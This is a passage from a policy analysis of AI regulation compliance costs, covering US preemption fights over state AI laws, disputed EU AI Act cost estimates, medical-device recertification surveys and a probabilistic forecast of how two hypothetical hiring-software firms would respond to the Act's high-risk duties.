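Neither vote is strong evidence of whether legislators believed the cost argument. House members were voting on taxes and health spending, and one Republican who voted yes, Marjorie Taylor Greene, later said she hadn't known about the AI clause. The Senate margin was so large because a compromise collapsed at the last minute, and even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion, voted to remove it.

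President Trump then tried to act without Congress through a December 2025 executive order that created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress an outline for a light national law that would override state AI laws, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement on state AI laws, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). The proposal singled out Colorado's SB 205, which the state had repealed two months earlier, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026).

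An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal move since that December. Federal pressure can still work if a state would rather change its law than defend it in court, as it did in Colorado.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a 269-page draft bill that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and, in exchange, require audits of the leading developers twice a year. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House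 Democrats rejected it within hours.

Congress had not passed a preemption law by early December 2026. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will take control in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the differences between states to continue but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard. A Democratic version would probably require more of developers in return for overriding state laws, so companies that campaigned for a single standard may like it less than they expected.

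### How much does a patchwork cost?

Defenders of the state laws can reply that opponents have asserted these costs more than they have measured them. The US Chamber's article mentions more than 1,100 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025, but companies have to obey only the bills that become law. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 measures adopted that year, many of them on narrow matters such as faked sexual images or the government's own use of AI.

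The total cost of multiple state laws depends on how much each additional law costs a company that already obeys one. Crenshaw and Richards argue that national businesses effectively follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. If so, complying with ten similar laws costs little more than complying with the strictest one, and the complaint is really about that law.

Suppose a developer spends $1 million on a safety plan for one state and $50,000 adapting it for each of nine others. It spends $1.45 million in total, compared with $10 million if it had to write a new plan for every state. But if each state also requires a $500,000 audit and doesn't accept another state's, the total rises to $6.45 million.

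So far, state laws for the largest AI models look relatively cheap to comply with. CSIS found that every framework it compared requires developers to write a safety plan, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. Audits are the most likely source of extra cost. California's legislature added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 and then removed it, and New York removed it from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. Illinois kept it in a bill it approved in 2026. If a second state adopted its own audit rules, the argument that developers face a patchwork of state laws would be much stronger.

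The argument is stronger for ordinary businesses that use AI to make decisions about people, because the rules they face differ more from state to state. From January, a tool that assists a hiring decision can fall under Colorado's law, while California's rules apply only if the tool effectively replaces human judgement. A national employer will need legal advice on both.

Even here, the Chamber's examples overstate the effect on small businesses. Crenshaw and Richards estimate that California's new privacy, cybersecurity and AI rules cost a small business nearly $16,000 a year, and they imagine a coffee shop owner who hesitates to use AI across state lines. But few coffee shops would be covered. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, California's AI rules apply to a business only if it has roughly $28 million in revenue, handles the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earns more than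 half its revenue from selling or sharing personal data. In a survey the Chamber reports, a third of small businesses said they would scale down their use of AI if they faced rules like these, but some owners may have been thinking of rules that wouldn't apply to them.

The states haven't measured compliance costs much better. Colorado's legislature passed SB 205 and replaced it two years later, and in that time no one published a reliable figure for what an annual assessment would cost a mid-sized employer. A few dozen companies could have done a trial assessment and reported how many hours it took.

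### Who gains from which prediction

A company risks little by predicting that a bill would force it out of a market. If legislators drop the bill, nobody can test the prediction. If they amend the bill and the company stays, it can credit the amendments. Exaggerating may also win concessions that an honest estimate wouldn't. But legislators can't ignore companies' warnings, because companies know their own costs better than anyone else.

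A company's threat to leave a market tends to be more credible when it is detailed. When Google announced that it would stop selling political adverts in the EU, it named the parts of the law it considered unworkable and gave a date, and it then stopped selling them. In their 2023 letter, the executives said that companies could move abroad, but they didn't name the companies or say when. To help expose bluffs, a legislative committee could ask every company that threatens to leave which product it would withdraw, what that product earns in the market, and which change to the text would keep it on sale.

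Sponsors, by contrast, are tempted to point out that the text forbids nothing, which is usually true but often irrelevant to the cost of compliance. Rodriguez said of SB 189 that "it just tells you" a machine has made the decision. But the law applies when a tool "materially influences" a decision. An employer whose recruiters glance at a software score has to work out whether that counts, and the legal advice adds to the cost of the law even if the answer is no.

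Some supporters of strict rules are willing to see some products leave the market. Uuk reports that The Future Society and two other groups wrote to EU leaders in November 2026, asking them to fully enforce the rules on the most advanced models, including through fines and removal from the market if necessary. European legislators used the same law that delayed the high-risk duties to ban apps that create sexual images of people without their consent. This position is more candid than insisting that no company will leave, but it is awkward for a bill's sponsor, who may be telling a nervous governor that every product will stay while allies say they would welcome losing some.

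## Forecasting what a rule will do in practice

A governor who trusts neither a bill's sponsor nor the companies it covers still has to guess what the bill will do. The usual sources are official cost estimates, company announcements and surveys of trade-body members. All three can be checked against past outcomes, and none predicts well whether companies will leave the market.

### From paperwork to €31 billion

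Most European governments estimate the cost of a rule with the standard cost model, which the Dutch first developed to measure paperwork. An analyst lists the tasks that a rule creates, estimates how long each takes, and multiplies:

> total cost = hours of work per product × hourly wage × number of products

The analyst then adds anything that firms have to buy, such as outside tests.

The European Commission commissioned an estimate of this kind for its 2021 AI Act proposal. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated what five duties would cost the developer of an average AI system, using a wage of €32 an hour.

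| Duty | Hours a year (rounded) | Labour cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 86 | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | 37 | €1,190 |
| Information for users | 113 | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | 27 | €864 |
| Robustness and accuracy | 79 | €2,533 |
| All five | 343 | €10,977 |

Security tests, extra data and a fifth of an employee's time add €18,300, for a total of about €29,277 a year.

This total is for an imaginary system worth €170,000, and it scales with the system's value. Compliance costs about 17 percent of that value each year, or about €293,000 for a system worth €1.7 million. But people quote the figure as a flat price per system. 송 (2026), in *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담*, reported on an American essay that put the yearly cost at about €29,300 per system and credited the figure to a technology website. That figure is almost certainly the 2021 estimate, rounded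 up.

The wage is also doubtful. Most of the experts at a workshop for the study thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. Doubling it would raise the total from €29,277 to about €53,000.

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, used this estimate to project a much larger cost. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* also predicted that the Act would reduce investment in AI by almost 20 percent. The €31 billion can be reconstructed from the work of Renda and colleagues, who had applied their 17 percent to a high forecast of all AI spending in the EU. Their results for 2021 to 2025 add up to €31.3 billion.

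But this was only an intermediate step for them. They then assumed that only 10 percent of AI systems would be high-risk, and that firms already do some of the required work as ordinary good practice.

| What the sum includes | Cost to the EU, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|
| Every AI system, with no credit for existing practice | €31.3bn |
| High-risk systems only, with credit for existing practice | €2.4bn |
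| The same, plus outside assessment of each system | €4.4bn |

CEPS, the research institute that led the study, objected that September. Its paper *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) said the €31 billion figure "grossly exaggerates" the cost because it ignored both adjustments. Mueller had also counted whole sectors as high-risk, more than a third of the economy, but the proposal covered particular uses within them, such as software that marks students or decides who gets into a school.

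CEPS was right about all of this but less convincing about small firms. Mueller had written that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS replied that the cost was €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system (documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring a product), then €71,400 a year. But in its study, CEPS itself adds these together, for a first-year total of €264,400 to €401,450 for a firm with 100 employees and no such system. Mueller's mistake was to compare the top of that range with a single year's profit. For the business in Mueller's example, compliance would take about 40 percent of profits in the first year but only about 7 percent a year after that.

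Both sides also relied on limited evidence. The cost estimate for the quality system comes mainly from interviews with one health software specialist at Philips, though six of eleven workshop participants found the figures realistic. The 10 percent share was an assumption, and the Commission's own range was 5 to 15 percent.

The larger figure, €31 billion, still appears in the press. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* uses it in the headline, but the article gives the trade body DIGITALEUROPE's estimate that complying with the Act costs €3.3 billion a year. That is less than a third of the €10.9 billion that Mueller predicted for 2025.

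### What the sums leave out

The standard cost model can't detect a de facto ban, because it assumes that every product stays on the market and its maker pays to comply. If a rule drove all suppliers away, actual compliance spending would be zero. Renda and colleagues came close to this point when they noted that some of their interviewees might avoid making regulated systems, and that this would lower the overall compliance cost. A low total can therefore mean either that a rule is cheap to comply with or that it has driven suppliers out of the market.

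The study also leaves out legal fees and the cost of delay, though it calls delay a major opportunity cost. Delay can easily cost more than the paperwork. *Making digital regulation work* estimates that a company needs 6 to 12 months to implement a single technical standard, and the European standards bodies were planning about 35 for the AI Act. If a product would earn €400,000 a year but reaches the market nine months late, its maker loses €300,000, about ten times the study's figure of €29,277.

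Expected liability is also missing, and for large companies it may be the biggest item. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) gives the example of Microsoft, which had $281.7 billion in revenue in its 2025 financial year, while its AI business was bringing in about $13 billion a year. Nagrath uses the maximum fine for forbidden practices, 7 percent of revenue, but even the 3 percent maximum for breaching the high-risk duties would be about $8.5 billion, or roughly two-thirds of the AI revenue.

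### Threats and surveys

Companies know their own delays and legal fears, so asking them seems a sensible way to fill these gaps. The best-known answer came from Sam Altman, who said in May 2023 that OpenAI would leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023) reported that Altman worried that the draft might class general models such as GPT-4 as high-risk, and that he saw "technical limits to what's possible".

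The EU's industry commissioner, Thierry Breton, treated the remark as a bargaining move and accused Altman of attempting blackmail (Malay Mail, 2023). Altman dropped the threat two days after making it. DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023) adds that Altman had already told Reuters he had heard the draft would be "pulled back".

Altman's forecast applied only if the draft became law, which he didn't expect. It didn't become law in that form, because the final Act gave general-purpose models duties of their own. OpenAI stayed, but that doesn't show whether it would have left under the draft. Later accounts often omit this context. DW's *Europe's AI bosses sound warning on soaring compliance costs* (2024) quoted the remark without the retraction, beside Apple's and Meta's actual delays, so a reader could easily mistake it for a third such case.

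A survey of hundreds of companies seems like better evidence than one executive's remark, and Europe's medical device industry has produced several such surveys. A 2017 regulation required manufacturers to get devices already on sale recertified under stricter rules, in most cases by May 2024. In April 2022, the trade body MedTech Europe (2022) asked 475 manufacturers about their plans. More than 85 percent of the devices with old certificates still lacked new ones, and certification took 13 to 18 months on average.

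The survey contains at least three answers to the question of how many devices would disappear:

- 54 percent of manufacturers did not intend to recertify their whole range, and those planning cuts expected to drop 33 percent of their devices on average.
- Across all manufacturers, the average planned cut was 20 percent.
- The total number of certified devices would fall by only about 5 percent.

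These figures can all be true. An average across companies gives a firm that drops five of its ten devices as much weight as one that keeps all of its 10,000. The total also hides some losses because it includes about 55,000 simple devices that needed certificates for the first time under the regulation. If those all stay on sale, the survey's figures imply a drop of about 13 percent among devices certified under the old rules. A campaigner could quote the 33 percent and an official the 5 percent, and both would be reporting the survey accurately.

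Nobody found out which was right, because in March 2023 EU legislators extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for riskier devices and the end of 2028 for the rest. The European Commission later said the extensions were meant to reduce the risk of shortages. The predictions may have helped to prevent the withdrawals they described, or the manufacturers may have exaggerated. The manufacturers had a reason to sound pessimistic because they knew the trade body would pass the results to EU institutions.

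Even after legislators had extended their deadlines, makers of diagnostic tests told a related survey (MedTech Europe, 2023) that they expected to discontinue 17 percent of their products, mostly because of the cost of certification. More time helps firms that are waiting in a queue for certification, but not those whose products earn less than a certificate costs.

Manufacturers also seem to be launching outside the EU first. Citeline's *Study* reports from MedTech Europe's 2024 survey that the number of large device makers choosing the EU for their first launch had fallen by 33 percent, and the number of small ones by 19 percent. The European Commission responded to the complaints by proposing simpler rules in December 2025, alongside its *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025).

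The regulation also covers some products with no medical purpose, and one small category of these may have emptied completely. The consultancy Emergo by UL found that nobody had applied to certify non-medical equipment that stimulates the brain with electric currents or magnetic fields. Makers may be waiting for a later deadline, or demand may be low. Either way, the category is too small for such a gap to show up in the survey's averages.

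### How accurate are official cost estimates?

Researchers have mostly tested official cost estimates for American environmental and workplace rules. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson, 2000) compared forecasts for 28 rules with later evidence of what they cost. Forecasters had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated only 3.

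The forecasts tended to overestimate total costs, but this is weaker evidence that warnings about cost are overblown than supporters of regulation often claim. The totals were too high largely because firms did less than expected. Some had already cleaned up before the rule applied, and others never fully complied. For most of the rules, the estimated cost per unit, such as a ton of pollution avoided, was often about right, and where it was wrong it was too low about as often as too high. The exception was rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits. Forecasters consistently overestimated the unit cost of these rules, apparently because firms found cheaper methods that nobody had foreseen.

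A firm considers its own cost, not the national total, when deciding whether to leave a market, so the finding that forecasts of total cost are usually too high is little help in predicting exit. New York City's hiring-audit law probably cost employers far less in total than anyone assuming full compliance would have forecast, because hardly any of them published an audit. That low compliance did not make an audit cheaper for the few employers that published one.

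In 2005 the White House budget office reviewed 47 federal rules and concluded that agencies tended to overestimate both costs and benefits, and benefits more often. When the Environmental Protection Agency re-examined a handful of its own rules about ten years later, it struggled to get reliable data on what firms had spent. All such reviews need firms that complied and can report what they spent, so a rule that drove every firm out of the market would be hard to include.

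The cost estimates Renda and colleagues collected for the GDPR, which resembles AI rules more closely, vary widely even after the fact. In a 2013 study, written before the law passed, the estimated cost to an average small or medium-sized firm was €3,000 to €7,200 a year. In a 2018 Dublin survey, nine out of ten such firms had spent €5,000 on getting ready. But in a 2020 report by DataGrail, a company that sells privacy software, 74 percent of the firms surveyed had spent more than $100,000. The surveys covered different firms and counted different activities as compliance. A forecaster could therefore judge the 2013 estimate either accurate or far too low, depending on which survey they used.

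### A procedure for making a forecast

Forecasting can still be useful, but a forecast has to predict behaviour directly, treat different suppliers separately, and be specific enough to turn out wrong. The following procedure produces such a forecast from information most legislative staff could gather in a few weeks.

1. **List who is covered.** Use the final text or the latest amendment. Include foreign suppliers and people who give products away, and look for exemptions, especially for products already on sale.
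2. **Find the duty that is hardest to meet.** Ask whether a careful supplier could show that it had complied. If no one could, the size of the compliance budget doesn't matter.
3. **Compare fixed cost with local margin.** Apply the exit condition separately to a large supplier, a small one and a non-commercial one. An average supplier may not resemble any of them.
4. **Ask whether the regulated part can be separated.** A supplier that can switch off one feature will seldom withdraw a whole product.
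5. **Judge enforcement.** Find out who can detect a violation, what the maximum fine is for a supplier of that size, and whether customers will ask for proof of compliance.
6. **Choose comparable past cases.** Do this before settling on a number, and include rules that hardly anyone noticed. Debates about regulation are full of dramatic cases because people remember them.
7. **Give probabilities.** Cover exit, delay, redesign and non-compliance, and leave a share for suppliers that simply comply. The shares should add up to 100 percent.
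8. **Name a date and a measure.** Otherwise a forecaster can always say that the exits are still coming, or that a delayed product was never going to launch.

Official data can make a forecast much easier to check. For medical devices, Gesundheit Österreich's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) presents the third in a series of EU-funded surveys, with data as of 31 October 2025. A series like this lets anyone compare a forecast with the number of products on sale at a known date. There seems to be no equivalent for AI systems.

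### Two hiring-software firms

The AI Act's high-risk duties are a good test case for forecasting because they will apply to hiring tools from 2 December 2027 and their effects are still unknown. Suppose two hypothetical firms in the EU each offer a tool that ranks job applicants. The small firm has 20 employees, sells only this tool and has customers only in the EU. The large firm sells business software worldwide, and its ranking tool is one feature among many.

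| Assumption | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide turnover | €3.1m | €10bn |
| What the tool earns in the EU each year, after all running costs | €310,000 | €60m |
| Value of the tool, for estimating compliance costs | €340,000 | €20m |

The small firm's turnover is scaled down from that of a model company, with 150 employees and revenue of €23.2 million, in Pellegrino's *The AI Act*. The small firm's profit is 10 percent of turnover, the average that ISACA's *The Potential Impact of the European Commission’s Proposed AI Act on SMEs* assumes for small and medium-sized firms. The large firm's figures are round numbers chosen for illustration.

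Both tools are high-risk because the Act lists software that evaluates job candidates. But the duties don't apply to the version each firm already sells unless the firm significantly changes its design, so they mainly affect new products and major upgrades. The exemption may not last long for the small firm if it builds on another company's language model. When that company retires the model, the small firm has to switch to a new one, and a regulator could well consider that a significant change.

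Among the main duties in the original proposal, ITIF (2021) lists a requirement that training data be complete and "free of errors". No large collection of CVs could meet that standard, so someone forecasting from the draft might have predicted a near-total exit. The final Act requires this only "to the best extent possible", which a careful developer can manage. The quality system is now probably the most expensive duty. The small firm will also have trouble describing training data it never saw, though the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give some documentation to the companies that build on them.

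**Cost against margin.** In Renda and colleagues' formula for small firms, about half of the set-up cost is fixed and the rest grows with the number of employees. Their figures include fees for outside assessors, but SoftwareSeni's *What EU AI Act Compliance Actually Costs an SMB* notes that makers of hiring tools can assess their own systems, so the estimate below leaves those fees out. It also assumes the set-up cost is spread over four years.

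| Small firm's yearly cost | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up quality and security systems, first documentation | €19,000 | €34,000 |
| One employee to oversee compliance | €62,000 | €62,000 |
| The five technical duties | €37,000 | €59,000 |
| Total | €118,000 | €155,000 |

Compliance would take between 38 and 50 percent of the small firm's profit. That is painful, but the firm would still earn more by staying. Its costs would have to reach twice the high estimate before the tool stopped paying for itself. SoftwareSeni also cites an industry statement with higher figures: €319,000 at the start and €150,000 a year. Spread over four years, these come to about €230,000 a year, which would still leave the firm a quarter of its profit. (The €319,000 may not be independent evidence. Renda and colleagues gave the same figure as their high estimate for a firm of 50.)

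The result depends on where the customers are. If half of the small firm's profit came from outside the EU, its EU profit would be €155,000, and compliance costs at the high estimate would use up all of it.

For the large firm, 17 percent of €20 million is about €3.4 million a year. Even if lawyers and better-paid engineers doubled that, compliance would cost less than an eighth of what the tool earns. The Commission's newer estimate, which 송 puts at €23,850 to €40,400, is for some high-risk systems that already fall under product-safety rules. It mainly covers the cost of adapting existing procedures, so it's of little use for a hiring-software start-up that has none.

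A university team that gives away a ranking tool has no profit margin to compare with compliance costs. The Act exempts much open-source software, but not high-risk systems. The team would probably take the tool down or relabel it as research software that isn't intended for hiring.

**Separability.** The large firm can switch off ranking for European customers and keep selling them payroll software. The small firm could keep functions such as scheduling interviews, but its customers pay for ranking. It can't easily avoid the Act's requirements by telling recruiters to treat the ranking as advice, as employers in New York could under the rule there. The Act exempts systems that do minor tasks unless they build profiles of people, which a tool that scores applicants on their abilities almost certainly does.

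**Enforcement.** The large firm can be fined up to 3 percent of turnover, or €300 million, for breaching the high-risk duties. It would leave the market only if it put the yearly chance of that fine above roughly 18 percent, but a much smaller risk could lead it to postpone an upgrade. Suppose a new version would add €10 million a year, and launching it before regulators have explained the rules carries a 2 percent chance of the maximum fine. Waiting six months for clear guidance would cost the firm €5 million but avoid an expected fine of €6 million, so it would keep selling the old version until then.

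The small firm's incentives are almost the reverse. Small firms face the lower of the two ceilings, so its maximum fine is 3 percent of €3.1 million, or about €93,000, which is less than a year of compliance costs. On these assumptions, the firm would save money by ignoring the duties and paying the maximum fine every year. But authorities can also order it to withdraw the tool, and its customers may be stricter still, since employers who use high-risk systems have duties of their own. A bank is unlikely to buy a tool that lacks the required paperwork, though a restaurant chain might not ask for it.

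After the GDPR, 6.5 percent of the German app developers in the 650-firm survey deleted an app for good. Makers of diagnostic tests expected to drop 17 percent of their products, but they were stating their plans to people who could change the rules. In New York, fewer than 5 percent of the employers that researchers checked had published an audit. GovAI's count of AI models suggests that large companies usually launch in the EU on time, and delay far more often than they stay away. Together, these past cases point to few exits, some delay by large firms and a lot of quiet non-compliance by small ones.

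The probabilities below are forecasts for 2 December 2028, a year after the duties begin. They are judgements, and someone who weighs the past cases differently could reasonably change most of them by ten percentage points.

| What the firm is doing in the EU | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Exit: it has withdrawn the tool | 10% | 2% |
| Delay: it sells the old version but is holding back a new one | 20% | 35% |
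| Redesign: it has changed the tool so that the duties don't apply | 15% | 8% |
| Non-compliance: it sells a covered tool without meeting the duties | 35% | 10% |
| Compliance: it sells a covered tool and meets the duties | 20% | 45% |

The chance of a de facto ban is probably below 1 percent, mainly because makers of hiring tools can keep selling existing versions. A de facto ban here means that at least nine out of ten of those makers are gone from the EU by that date. The forecast should change if regulators decide that replacing the underlying model ends a tool's exemption, since many small firms would then have to comply much sooner.

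One firm's decision isn't enough to judge a forecast that it had a 10 percent chance of leaving the EU market. A researcher could instead list 100 small firms that sell ranking tools in the EU on 1 December 2027 and check a year later which ones still sell to employers in Germany. If each firm has a 10 percent chance of leaving and they decide independently, about 10 will have left. Anything from 4 to 16 would be unsurprising, while 40 would show that the forecast was badly wrong. But one large fine or a recession could push many firms out together, so the researcher should also check whether the missing tools are still on sale in the United States.

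Non-compliance is harder to count. Makers of high-risk systems must register them in an EU database, but a tool missing from it could be either non-compliant or old enough to be exempt. To tell the two apart, the researcher would need to record in 2027 when each version launched, before firms have a reason to be vague about it.
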